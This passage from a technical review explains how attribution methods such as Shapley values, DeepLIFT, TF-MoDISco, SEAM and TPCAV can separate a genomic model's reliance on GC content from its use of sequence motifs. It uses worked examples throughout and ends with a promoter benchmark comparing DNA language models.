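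*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a sequence, start from the reference, replace its bases with those of the input one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each step. A position's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when the positions in the set S come from the input and the rest come from the reference, then

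aᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In the toy model with an empty reference, the motif's 3 points appear only when the last of its four bases arrives. Each base is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 0.75 points. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that are complete and meet two further conditions. Absent features must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every context.

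Computing exact Shapley values requires an output for each of the 2ᴸ sets of positions. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient exact method is known. Researchers commonly sample random orders of the positions instead, which takes about L predictions per order. Lundberg and Lee adapted DeepLIFT into *DeepSHAP*, which approximates Shapley values by passing multipliers back through the network. Current software usually runs DeepSHAP against several references and averages the results.

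| Method | Complete? | Network runs for 1,000 bases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In silico mutagenesis | no | 3,000 |
| Gradient times input | only if the model is linear | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | yes, apart from numerical error | 400 (20 references × 20 steps) |
| DeepLIFT | yes | 20 (one per reference) |
| DeepSHAP | depends on the architecture | 20 (one per reference) |
| Shapley values, sampled | yes | about 1,000 per order |
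| Shapley values, exact | yes | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ per reference |

The backward methods also need a backward pass in each run. The completeness column largely follows a comparison by Sarpong and Commey.

The auditor also has to choose which output to divide. A classifier usually computes an unbounded score, the logit, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the logit. If the toy score is a logit, the motif raises it from 2.4 to 5.4, but the probability rises only from 0.917 to 0.996. The motif looks minor on the probability scale only because GC content had already brought the probability close to 1. For models that predict a profile of values along the DNA, Nagai and colleagues warn that how the analyst reduces the profile to a single number can strongly affect the attributions.

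### What each reference leaves in the map

A complete method explains only the difference between the input and the reference, so features they share get no credit. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each variable half the credit. With the reference (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ hasn't changed. Each answer is correct for its own reference. Similarly, if the reference promoter has a −35 box, the method will give all the credit to the −10 box, even if the model requires both.

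Three kinds of reference are common for DNA. An all-zero reference, the default in most implementations, contains no bases. A base-frequency reference fills every column with the expected frequencies, such as 0.25 for each base when the GC content is 50%. The third kind is a set of shuffled copies of the input, which usually keep its dinucleotide counts. For random references, completeness means that the averaged contributions add up to the model's output on the input minus its mean output on the references (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024).

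For the toy input, the three references give the following results:

| Reference | Output on the reference | Contributions from GC content | Contributions from the motif | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all zeros | 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 50% GC in every column | 2.01 | 0.4 | 2.99 | 3.39 |
| dinucleotide shuffles | 2.65 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

With the all-zero reference, every G and C gets 0.4 for its base alone. With the 50% GC reference, each G or C gets +0.2 and each A or T gets −0.2, so only the excess over 50% remains in the total. The shuffles have the same GC content as the input, so the reference output already includes the effect of GC content, which contributes nothing to the total.

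The small numbers in the motif column come from chance matches. Of the toy input's 12 dinucleotide-preserving orders, only the original has GATA at positions 3 to 6. If all 12 are equally likely, the average output on the shuffles is 2.4 + 3/12 = 2.65. The 50% GC reference has a similar but much smaller effect, because the product of four 0.25s is 1/256.

The contributions from composition cancel in the total, but they can still be nonzero at individual positions. Suppose the references are shuffles that keep only the single-base counts. Every position then holds a G or C in 60% of the references. Each G or C in the input gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.16 from GC content, and each A or T gets 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24. The six positive values and four negative ones cancel exactly. But a GC-rich stretch within the sequence will still have a positive sum, even though the effect of GC content on the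 prediction doesn't depend on where the G's and C's are. Such a stretch in a map made with shuffled references is therefore not necessarily a motif.

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer a reference that conveys a complete absence of signal and has an output near zero, such as a black picture for an image model. Shuffled references don't meet this standard if a DNA model relies on composition, because shuffled copies of a positive sequence will score well above zero. For an audit, though, the high score is useful because it can reveal that reliance.

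### Background, composition and order

The output on the shuffles makes it possible to split the whole prediction into three terms. Let B be the average output on a neutral background, for example random sequences with 50% GC, and let S(x) be the average output on shuffles of the input. Adding and subtracting both averages gives

f(x) = B + [S(x) − B] + [f(x) − S(x)]

The first term is what the model predicts for a typical background sequence. The second measures composition, because every sequence with the same k-mer counts and the same ends has the same set of shuffles and therefore the same S(x). The third measures order, meaning whatever the shuffles destroy in this sequence's arrangement. By completeness, an attribution map made with those shuffles as references sums to this third term.

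Chance matches change the split of the toy prediction from 2.0 + 0.4 + 3.0 to 2.01 + 0.64 + 2.75. One shuffle in 12 recreates the motif, which moves a quarter of a point from order to composition. The error is large because the input is short. In a sequence of a few hundred bases, a four-base motif would appear at a given place in only about one shuffle in 256, and the error would be about 0.01.

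An auditor can calculate all three terms from predictions alone, without any attribution method. This takes little compute, so the auditor can use hundreds of shuffles to reduce the noise. With 20 random shuffles of the toy input, the standard error of S(x) would be about 0.19, nearly half of the 0.4 points that GC content contributes. The auditor can also calculate the second term for every test sequence and check how well it separates positives from negatives. Unlike a composition-only model, this check measures the compositional signal that the audited model itself responds to. The yeast-origin model of Piroozeh and colleagues, which distinguished origins poorly from their shuffled copies, would probably have a large second term for many origins.

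Changing the background only moves points between the first two terms. In *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues (2026) inserted motifs into 20 randomly chosen stretches of human chromosome 12. Stretches like these could also serve as the neutral background here. The choice of k matters more, because it determines which patterns count as composition and which as order. Even k = 3 is too large for the toy input, CCGATAGCGT, because no other ordering of its letters has the same 3-mers. The third term would therefore be zero for any model.

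The identity also can't separate composition from order when the two interact. Suppose the motif added 5 times the GC fraction to the output instead of a fixed 3 points. At 60% GC, it would still add 3 points, so the output would be the same and the three terms almost the same, but the third term would include an effect that depends on composition. Shuffling a single input can't reveal this difference, but placing the motif in sequences with different GC content would.

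### Shuffled references in practice

Prakash and colleagues compared the three kinds of reference on simulated data where they knew which positions mattered. They took 400-base regions of open chromatin (DNA that proteins can easily reach) from five human cell lines and found the motifs in them. They then shuffled the rest of each region and put the motifs back in their original places. After fine-tuning two networks on these sequences, they ranked the positions by attribution size and checked how well the ranking picked out the motifs.

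DeepLIFT consistently did better with shuffled references than with an all-zero or base-frequency reference. More shuffles helped, up to about 20 per sequence. The choice of reference mattered more than the choice between DeepLIFT's two rules for nonlinear steps.

This supports using shuffles to find motifs, but the test favoured shuffles. The simulated sequences were dinucleotide shuffles with motifs added, so the shuffled references looked much like the training data. Positives and negatives also had similar backgrounds, to remove any difference in GC content. The networks therefore had little opportunity to learn a GC shortcut, and the benchmark doesn't test how well the references reveal one.

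Krumwiede and colleagues used the same recipe to study a repetitive stretch of human DNA that controls an interferon gene. They trained a network to predict how open the DNA is from 4,228 bases at a time, then ran DeepLIFT/SHAP, an implementation of the averaged method, with 20 dinucleotide shuffles of each input. In silico mutagenesis of one such input would have taken 12,684 predictions.

Unfamiliar input is a problem here, as in the embedding tests. A model's output may fall on a shuffled sequence because a motif is gone or because the sequence no longer resembles a genome, and the third term mixes the two effects. To check, one can put the suspected motif back into the shuffled sequences and see whether the output recovers, or repeat the calculation with real genomic sequences of matching composition, although these may contain functional motifs of their own.

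### Repeated motifs share the credit

Complete methods avoid the zero scores that saturation causes, but they must divide a limited total among all the copies of a motif. If one copy of GATA is enough for the full 3 points and a sequence contains two, each copy gets 1.5. With ten copies, each gets 0.3, or less than 0.1 per base. In the toy model with an all-zero reference, a single G or C gets 0.4. An auditor who keeps only the highest-scoring positions could conclude that the model ignores the motif and relies on GC content.

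Shrikumar and colleagues saw this sharing in a simulation where they inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into random DNA. When a sequence had several TAL1 motifs, the importance was spread across them, so the scores fell into distinct tiers. Adding the contributions of all copies restores the total. This sum is also fairer to compare with the total from composition, which likewise comes from many bases.

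For in silico mutagenesis, the solution is to mutate the copies together. Krumwiede and colleagues did this with the interferon repeat, whose core consists of seven nearly identical 192-base units. They replaced the units with seven copies of a consensus sequence and made each mutation in all seven at once, so that intact copies couldn't mask its effect. This required 576 mutant sequences. Saturation can also occur within one motif if the model still detects it with a single wrong base. Prakash and colleagues suggest mutating short windows instead of single bases.

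### Models that read several bases at a time

Some genomic language models read *tokens*, which are fragments of several bases. A complete attribution then gives one number per token, and the auditor has to convert these into scores for individual bases. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) examined this conversion in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*. They fine-tuned DNABERT-2 to recognise human promoters without a TATA box, in 251-base sequences, and fruit-fly enhancers, which were mostly about 2,000 bases long.

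Their attribution method was AttnLRP, one of a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods pass the output back through the network, dividing it at each layer so that the total stays the same. AttnLRP adds rules for attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens.

Kurth and colleagues compared two ways of converting token scores into base scores, and two ways of converting in the other direction:

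| Conversion | Rule | Keeps the total? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| token to bases | give every base the token's full score | no |
| token to bases | divide the score equally among the bases | yes |
| bases to token | add the base scores | yes |
| bases to token | average the base scores | no |

For a six-base token with a score of 0.6, the first rule gives each base 0.6, for a total of 3.6, and the second gives each base 0.1. Kurth and colleagues found that the rules that don't preserve the total made DNABERT-2's maps more similar to those of a convolutional network trained on the same data. They suggest that equal division dilutes the score of an important base when its neighbours in the token don't matter. But the first rule gives long tokens more weight, so it isn't suitable for measuring how much of a prediction comes from composition. A motif-finding program returned similar patterns under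 both rules.

A second difficulty is that DNABERT-2 adds two special tokens to every input, one to summarise the sequence and one to mark its end. These tokens received a large part of the total attribution, and the longer the sequence, the less was left for its bases. Kurth and colleagues removed them and rescaled the remaining scores to lie between −1 and 1. This made the patterns visible, but the scores no longer add up to the output, so they can't be read as shares of the prediction.

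On the promoter data, the maps highlighted GC-boxes, short GC-rich patterns that match a known motif. But the positive sequences were also 62% G and C, compared with 48% for the negatives, and Kurth and colleagues note that the models seem to discriminate by GC-rich regions. The map doesn't distinguish between DNABERT-2 recognising a motif and responding to GC content. Lundberg and Lee explain that the original form of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference set to zero. AttnLRP likewise has no reference with the same composition as the input, so a response to GC content would remain in the map.

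Shuffled references are awkward for a model like this because a shuffled sequence generally splits into different tokens, and often into a different number of them, so its tokens don't line up with the input's. The three-term identity doesn't require aligned tokens, because it uses only the model's outputs. Running the fine-tuned model on dinucleotide shuffles of the same promoters would show how much of each score remains when most of the GC-boxes are broken up but the GC content stays at 62%.

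## Grouping contributions into composition, motifs and their arrangement

To separate the effect of a motif such as the GC-box from that of overall GC content, the auditor has to define features such as "GC content" and "motif present" and measure what each contributes. This is harder than adding up scores because a motif may have a larger effect in a GC-rich sequence, and GC-rich sequences may contain the motif more often.

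### The average, single-feature effects and interactions

The *functional ANOVA*, also called the Hoeffding decomposition, writes a model as a sum of terms, one for each subset of its features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, trace it to Hoeffding's work of 1948. For GC content G and motif presence M, it is

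f(G, M) = f₀ + f_G(G) + f_M(M) + f_GM(G, M)

If the two features are independent, every term follows from averages:

- f₀ = E[f], the average output
- f_G = E[f | G] − f₀, the effect of GC content alone
- f_M = E[f | M] − f₀, the effect of the motif alone
- f_GM = f − f₀ − f_G − f_M, the interaction

Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | No motif | Motif |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low GC | 0 | 1 |
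| High GC | 2 | 5 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 2. High-GC sequences average 3.5 and low-GC ones 0.5, so the GC term is +1.5 or −1.5. Sequences with the motif average 3 and those without it 1, so the motif term is +1 or −1. For a high-GC sequence with the motif, the average and the two terms add up to 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5. The actual score is 5, so the interaction term is 0.5.

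Another common measure of interaction is the difference of differences. The motif adds 3 points at high GC and 1 point at low GC, so the interaction is (5 − 2) − (1 − 0) = 2. The ANOVA expresses the same effect on a different scale, spreading it over the four cells as +0.5 in two and −0.5 in the other two.

### Shapley values for groups of features

Shapley values also work for groups of features. The formula is the same as for single positions, except that S is now a set of groups and v(S) is the average output when only those groups are fixed to their values in the input. For the high-GC sequence with the motif, fixing GC content first moves the average from 2 to 3.5 and then to 5, so each feature gets 1.5. Fixing the motif first moves it from 2 to 3 and then to 5, so the motif gets 1 and GC content gets 2. The mean over both orders is 1.75 for GC content and 1.25 for the motif, which is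 each feature's own ANOVA term plus half of the interaction.

With three groups, an exact calculation needs only eight average outputs, but a group's Shapley value generally isn't the sum of its bases' individual values. Suppose a model adds 3 points only if TATAAT is present and a C follows it, and the reference scores 0. If the seven bases are scored separately, each gets 3/7 of a point, so TATAAT gets 2.57 in total and the C gets 0.43. If TATAAT and the C are scored as two groups, each gets 1.5. Both results add up to 3, so auditors should choose the groups before they look at the scores.

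The auditor can define composition and arrangement through a series of sequences, since neither is a set of positions. The series starts from a neutral background, changes its composition, inserts the motifs at random places, and finally moves them to their real places. Each feature's contribution is the change in the average output at its step. The auditor can change composition at any step, but arrangement has no meaning until the motifs are present, so only three of the six orders are possible. The auditor can average the contributions over those three.

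### When GC content and the motif are correlated

In real data the two features often occur together. Suppose half of all sequences have high GC, and the motif occurs in 80% of these but only 20% of the rest. The example model's average output then rises to 2.3. To find its output when only "high GC" is known, we have to fill in the missing motif information, which we can do in two ways.

Drawing the motif *independently* means using its overall frequency of 50%, which gives (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. Drawing it *conditionally* means using its frequency among high-GC sequences, which gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4. The table shows how this choice changes the Shapley values of a high-GC sequence with the motif. It also includes a second model, which gives 5 points for high GC and does not use the motif.

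| Model | How the missing feature is drawn | GC content | Motif | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses both features | independently | 1.60 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| Uses both features | conditionally | 1.45 | 1.25 | 2.70 |
| Uses only GC | independently | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Uses only GC | conditionally | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.50 |

In the last row, the motif gets 30% of the credit even though the model never uses it, because knowing that the motif is present makes high GC more likely. An auditor who used conditional draws could therefore mistake a model that relies only on a shortcut for a partly mechanistic one. Conditional draws measure how well a feature predicts the output, which can be worth knowing but does not show whether the model uses the feature.

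Independent draws suit an audit better, but they give a lot of weight to combinations that are rare in the data, such as high GC without the motif, where the model has had little training. An auditor can hardly avoid these sequences, because they are also the ones on which a shortcut fails.

### Dividing explained variance

The same tools can summarise a whole dataset. When the features are independent, the variance of the model's output is the sum of the variances of the ANOVA terms. In the first example this is 1.5² + 1² + 0.5² = 3.5, of which GC content accounts for 64%, the motif for 29% and the interaction for 7%.

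When features are correlated, the variances of the terms no longer add up to the output's variance. Ferrere and colleagues describe a generalised decomposition that requires only that each term be uncorrelated with any function of a proper subset of its features. They give an explicit solution for yes-or-no features when every combination can occur. Applied to the correlated example, it leaves the GC term at ±1.5 and the motif term at ±1, while the interaction becomes +0.2 for the common combinations and −0.8 for the rare ones. The variances of these terms add up to 3.41, but the output's variance is 5.21. The missing 1.80, about a third of the total, arises because the GC and motif effects tend to rise and fall together, so it can't be assigned to either feature alone.

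Shapley values divide this shared part anyway. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, apply them to R², the fraction of the variance in a measured outcome Y that a set of features explains:

R²(S) = Var(E[Y | features in S]) / Var(Y)

A feature's share is the average increase in R² when it is added to the model, taken over every order in which the features can be added. Suppose composition alone explains 0.40 of the variance in a binding measurement, motifs alone explain 0.35, and both together explain 0.50. Composition adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its share is 0.275. The motifs' share is 0.225. Unlike differences between AUCs, these shares add up to the whole, but they don't show that half of the explained variance could come from either source, so it is better to report the three R² values as well.

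This definition uses conditional averages, so it has the weakness described above. It assigns the motif 18% of the GC-only model's output variance. Jiang and colleagues' software calculates R² shares exactly for gradient-boosted decision trees, which usually take a table of features as input. The software would suit a predictor that receives GC content, motif counts and spacings instead of the raw sequence.

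### Finding motifs in high-scoring segments

The calculations so far assume that the auditor already knows which motifs matter. *TF-MoDISco* looks for them in the attribution maps of many sequences. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe the procedure, which has four main steps:

1. Add up the scores in sliding windows and compare the sums with those from dinucleotide-shuffled sequences. If there are no shuffles, use a noise curve fitted to the scores themselves.
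2. Keep the windows that stand out, extend them slightly and remove overlaps. The resulting segments are called *seqlets*.
3. Measure how similar the seqlets are to one another and discard those that look like noise.
4. Cluster the rest, align and average each cluster to form a motif, trim its edges and merge near-duplicates.

The similarity measure in the third step is

similarity(x, y) = Σᵢ min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) · sign(xᵢ) · sign(yᵢ) / Σᵢ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|)

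The similarity measure gives more weight to agreement at many positions than to a match at one high peak. Take a segment with the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). A second segment that shares only the 4 and is zero elsewhere has a similarity of 4/11 to the first. A third that has a zero instead of the 4 but matches everywhere else has a similarity of 7/11. Ordinary correlation reverses the ranking, giving 0.98 for the second segment and 0.87 for the third.

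Yang and Mahony (2026), in *TPCAV*, ran TF-MoDISco on networks that predict where particular proteins bind human DNA. For most proteins, the known motif was among the top three patterns. But many of the top patterns contained only a single high-scoring base, which they suggest may reflect local GC content. If so, TF-MoDISco can report a composition effect as a weak motif.

If the effect is spread more thinly, TF-MoDISco will probably miss it. Suppose that 600 G's and C's in a 1,000-base sequence contribute 0.01 points each, or 6 in total, and one motif contributes 3. A 20-base window of only G's and C's scores just 0.2. TF-MoDISco would find the motif but miss the G's and C's, which account for two thirds of the prediction. Comparing windows with shuffled sequences doesn't help, because the shuffles have the same diffuse scores.

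A simple check is to add up all the scores outside the seqlets. This requires a reference that leaves composition in the map, such as the all-zero reference, rather than shuffled sequences. By default, TF-MoDISco adjusts its threshold so that between 3% and 20% of windows pass. Even a model that has learned no motifs will therefore produce some candidate segments.

### Inserting a pattern into many backgrounds

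A pattern found in attribution maps is still only a hypothesis about the model. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, test such hypotheses by inserting a pattern at position i in N background sequences and averaging the change in the output:

importance = (1/N) Σₙ [ f(background n with the pattern at i) − f ]

ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind short RNAs, was trained separately on each of 244 experiments. The RNAs were about 40 bases long, and each test used 1,000 background sequences. Of all possible 6-mers tested for the protein RBFOX1, its known motif, UGCAUG, had the highest importance. Each additional copy of the motif raised the prediction by roughly the same amount, but two copies had less effect when they were very close together.

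The same method can therefore measure arrangement. The auditor inserts motif A alone, motif B alone, and both at a distance d, and then calculates

interaction(d) = importance(A and B at distance d) − importance(A) − importance(B)

A value that changes with d shows that the model's response depends on spacing.

A general effect of composition largely cancels out, because each background appears both with and without the pattern. To detect it, the auditor has to insert composition as a separate pattern. Koo and colleagues did this after they noticed high scores for G's and C's near the 3′ end of many RNAs. They placed the best motif in the middle of each background and GCGCGC at one end or the other. GC content at the 3′ end affected the predictions in nearly all the experiments, although the size of the effect varied by protein. They don't know the cause but note that several laboratory steps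 could have introduced such a bias. A k-mer histogram would capture this effect only partly, because the effect depends on where the G's and C's are.

Global importance analysis can also make an effect of composition look like the effect of a motif. Inserting GCGCGC into a 41-base background with 50% GC adds three G's or C's on average, which raises the GC content by about 7 percentage points. A model that responds only to GC content would give this pattern a positive importance. Subtracting the average effect of inserting scrambled versions of the pattern would correct for this.

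Averaging over all backgrounds can also hide an interaction. In the first example, the motif adds 1 point at low GC and 3 at high GC, but its global importance is 2 if there are equal numbers of both backgrounds. Sorting the backgrounds by GC content would reveal the difference.

Koo and colleagues got consistent results with seven kinds of background, including shuffled and real sequences, but they attribute this to the unusual diversity of the RNAs in their dataset, so choosing backgrounds for other datasets may need more care. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, which predicts protein binding in plant DNA, inserted each motif found by TF-MoDISco at five positions in 1,000 real sequences that the protein doesn't bind. These real negatives have the advantage of resembling the model's training data.

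### Fitting a simpler model to the network

A *surrogate model* is a simple model that an analyst fits to the predictions of a complex one. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, built a framework of this kind called *SQUID*. It makes 100,000 variants of a sequence, usually by mutating each base with a probability of 10%, and records the network's prediction for each variant. It then fits

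φ = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ(base at position i), and prediction = g(φ)

The weights θᵢ are the attribution map. The curve g lets the output level off, and a noise model describes how far the predictions scatter around that curve. SQUID can also include a weight for each pair of positions to capture interactions.

The curve matters because genomic networks saturate. The protein AP-1 recognises a seven-base site, and almost any two mutations in the site lowered the network's prediction to near background, so a third has little further effect. A purely additive surrogate can't represent this, and a pairwise one would show interactions throughout the site. For one representative sequence, a linear surrogate reached an R² of 0.584 and the version with a curve reached 0.862.

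SQUID's usual library is poorly suited to detecting a composition effect because its variants differ little in composition. If a 1,000-base sequence has 60% GC, about 95% of its variants will have between 57% and 60%. Most of the effect of GC content goes into the constant θ₀. The rest appears as small, similar weights on all the G's and C's, which are easy to mistake for noise.

Averaging maps from many places in the genome can reveal such weak preferences. When Seitz and colleagues averaged maps around 50 binding sites of the mouse protein Nanog, they found a slight preference for AT-rich stretches at regular intervals beside the motif. The same preference appeared when they averaged maps from two other attribution methods. Seitz and colleagues think it probably reflects how DNA wraps around nucleosomes, the protein spools that package it. The preference would then partly concern arrangement,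 because the spacing of the stretches matters as well as their AT content.

A surrogate can also use named features directly. The software package *PoolParty* includes an example with SpliceAI, a network that predicts where cells cut and rejoin RNA. Its developers inserted splice sites of varying strength at varying distances from an existing site and studied the predictions with a simple model. For a composition audit, the library could vary GC content and motif presence independently, and the surrogate could be

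φ = β₀ + β_G · GC + β_M · motif + β_GM · GC · motif

If 0 and 1 stand for low and high GC, the scores in the first example give β₀ = 0, β_G = 2, β_M = 1 and β_GM = 2. The composition effect then has its own coefficient, so the constant can't absorb it.

### Separating signals by their sensitivity to mutation

Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues describe *SEAM*, a newer framework from the same group, in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*. They again start with 100,000 variants of one sequence, but compute a DeepSHAP map for each instead of fitting one map to all of them. They then cluster the maps by similarity and look at which mutations the members of each cluster share. Unlike TF-MoDISco, which clusters short segments, SEAM clusters whole maps, so it keeps the positions of the motifs relative to one another.

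To decide which positions define a cluster, SEAM calculates the entropy of the bases at each position:

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b), summed over the four bases b

With a 10% mutation rate, a position that doesn't matter keeps its original base in 90% of the variants and has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. If every member of a cluster has the same base at a position, the entropy is 0, which suggests that the base is part of a motif the cluster depends on. SEAM sets the attributions to zero wherever the entropy is below half of 0.63 bits and averages what remains over all clusters to get the *background*. It then scales the background to each cluster's map and subtracts it, leaving the *foreground*, which consists mainly of motifs.

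SEAM's background includes a diffuse composition effect. Seitz and colleagues examined ChromBPNet, a network that predicts how open DNA is, at the promoter of the human gene PPIF. The background followed GC content, and subtracting it made the motifs clearer. In fruit-fly enhancers, the background was often rich in A and T. An auditor should therefore keep the background that SEAM removes.

The backgrounds were very similar in networks trained on data from two different laboratory methods for measuring open DNA. Seitz and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds probably reflect real biological properties of the sequence. The similarity makes it unlikely that they come from a quirk of one method or one network, but both networks could still be using a shortcut. GC content could be correlated with open DNA in both datasets without causing it, and both networks would then learn the same cue.

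The background also isn't a pure measure of composition, because it may contain anything that survives scattered mutations, possibly including a group of weak binding sites that can replace one another. SEAM's DeepSHAP maps use dinucleotide shuffles as references, so their totals leave out the overall effect of GC content, which the auditor still has to measure separately.

SEAM is more informative about arrangement. In the promoter of the human gene PIK3R3, two mutations had little effect separately but together created a CAAT box motif. A nearby initiator motif, which had been inactive in the network's predictions, then became important, and the predicted direction of transcription reversed. SEAM measures such interactions by comparing the median predictions of clusters with both elements intact, only one intact, or neither intact, and calculating the difference of differences as in the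 first example. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that estimates interactions between all pairs of features in a sequence by changing one feature and observing how the attribution of the other changes.

### Testing for concepts inside the network

Yang and Mahony's own method, *TPCAV*, tests how concepts affect a network's predictions without needing scores for single bases. The user defines a concept through examples, such as random genomic sequences with a certain motif inserted, and supplies control sequences without it. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce in one of the network's inner layers, and the direction that best separates them represents the concept. TPCAV then combines this direction with attributions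 for the same layer to determine whether moving towards the concept raises or lowers the predictions.

TCAV, an older version of the method, gave the implausible result that the motif of the protein CTCF lowered predictions of CTCF binding in one cell line. Several units in the network responded to the motif, some raising the output and others lowering it, and the classifier had relied on the ones that lowered it. TPCAV first transforms the layer's activity into uncorrelated components, and with this change all the expected motifs had positive effects.

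TPCAV can show composition directly by treating it as a concept. Yang and Mahony tested many classes of repetitive DNA and found that their protein-binding networks most often represented simple GC-rich sequence. They suggest that the networks use it as a sign of open DNA. About a third of the negative training sequences were matched to the positives in GC content, but this evidently wasn't enough to remove the cue.

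Motif concepts are more easily confused with composition. Yang and Mahony inserted 12, 24 or 36 copies of a motif into 1,024 bases. Thirty-six copies of a ten-base motif make up about a third of the sequence, so a GC-rich motif changes the overall composition considerably. Yang and Mahony therefore used linear regression to remove the part of each motif's score that its GC content could explain. This reduces the confusion, but it can also lower the score of a GC-rich motif that the network uses. Control sequences with scrambled copies of the same motif would be a more direct solution.

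Because TPCAV works on inner layers, it also applies to models that take tokens as input. In a DNABERT-2 model fine-tuned to recognise binding sites of the protein FOXA1, the motifs of FOXA1 and of a known partner ranked among the top concepts, and both raised the predictions. This effect on the output is better evidence that the model uses a motif than the classifier's accuracy, which shows only that the layer contains information about the motif.

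Yang and Mahony also examined two models that take measurements of open DNA as input along with the sequence. Several GC-rich motif concepts lowered these models' predictions, whereas GC-rich concepts had generally raised the predictions of the sequence-only networks. This is consistent with the sequence-only networks having used GC content as a proxy for open DNA. But the models also differed in architecture and training data, so a firmer test would train the same network with and without the measurements.

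## Testing features separately with designed sequences

In natural DNA, motifs and composition usually occur together, so neither accuracy nor attribution maps can fully separate a model's response to one from its response to the other. The auditor can instead build sequences in which the two vary independently and see which changes the model's output.

With two levels of each feature, this takes four groups of sequences. Suppose a promoter model gives these average scores:

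| | UP element misplaced | UP element in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background 45% A and T | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Background 65% A and T | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Raising the AT content adds 2.0 points in one column and 2.2 in the other, or 2.1 on average. Moving the UP element into place adds 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.3 on average. Most real promoters belong in the bottom right cell and most other DNA in the top left, so natural data mainly show the total gap of 2.4, and the auditor needs the other two cells to divide that gap between AT content and the UP element.

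### The Mechanistic Invariance Test

Cheng and Zhang applied this idea to *E. coli* promoters in their Mechanistic Invariance Test. A promoter with a damaged −10 box can recover activity if it has an UP element in the right place or an *extended −10 element*, the bases TGT directly before the box. The benchmark contains 650 sequences of 100 bases in eight classes:

| Class | Sequences | Origin | −10 box | Compensating elements |
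| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | natural | TATAAT | none |
| B | 100 | natural | weak | none |
| C | 100 | synthetic | TATAAT | none |
| D | 100 | synthetic | TGTAAT | none |
| E | 100 | synthetic | TGTAAT | UP element and extended −10 |
| F | 50 | synthetic | TGTAAT | all elements |
| G | 50 | natural | weak | present |
| H | 50 | synthetic | TGTAAT | as in E, but with the UP element misplaced |

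The two main scores compare log-likelihoods within pairs of sequences:

- compensation score = share of pairs in which E scores higher than D
- scrambled-control score = share of pairs in which E scores higher than H

Guessing gives 0.5 on both the compensation score and the scrambled control. The UP element is about 89% A and T in a background of 55%, so a model that only counts A's and T's should get a high compensation score, but it should get about 0.5 on the scrambled control because E and H contain the same bases. A model that has learned the arrangement should do well on both.

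| Model | Compensation score | Scrambled-control score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HyenaDNA | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Evo2-1B | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GROVER | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Caduceus | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 6-mer frequencies from *E. coli* | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Position-aware rule | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Same rule, relative positions only | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Thermodynamic model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
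| Position-aware rule without positions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Of the five language models, only HyenaDNA had a compensation score significantly above 0.5 after correction for multiple tests. None of the five did well on the scrambled control, but class H has only 50 sequences, so that score has a standard error of about 0.07. A score of 0.40 is therefore compatible with guessing, and the values below 0.5 aren't evidence that a model favours misplaced elements.

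### A rule with about 100 parameters

Cheng and Zhang wrote the position-aware rule to show that the test is solvable. It adds up five terms:

score = S₋₃₅ + S₋₁₀ + U + T − 0.5 (d − 17)²

The two S terms measure how well the bases at the expected positions match each box, with one weight for each possible base at each of six positions. U is 2 if at least 70% of the bases at positions 15–23 are A or T, and 0 otherwise. T is 1.5 if TGT occupies positions 50–52, and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises any spacing d other than 17.

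This rule contains the positions used in the benchmark, so its success is unsurprising. The relative version is a fairer control. It searches both strands for the boxes and requires only that they be 15 to 19 bases apart, with the UP element upstream and TGT next to the −10 box. It still reached 1.00 and 0.92.

Removing parts of the position-aware rule shows which ones matter. Without positional constraints, it scored 0.63 and 0.56, close to HyenaDNA's scores. Without the terms for the UP element and extended −10, it gave both sequences in every pair the same score. Its compensation score was therefore 0.00, because the formula counts a tie as a loss. Counting each tie as half a win would give 0.50.

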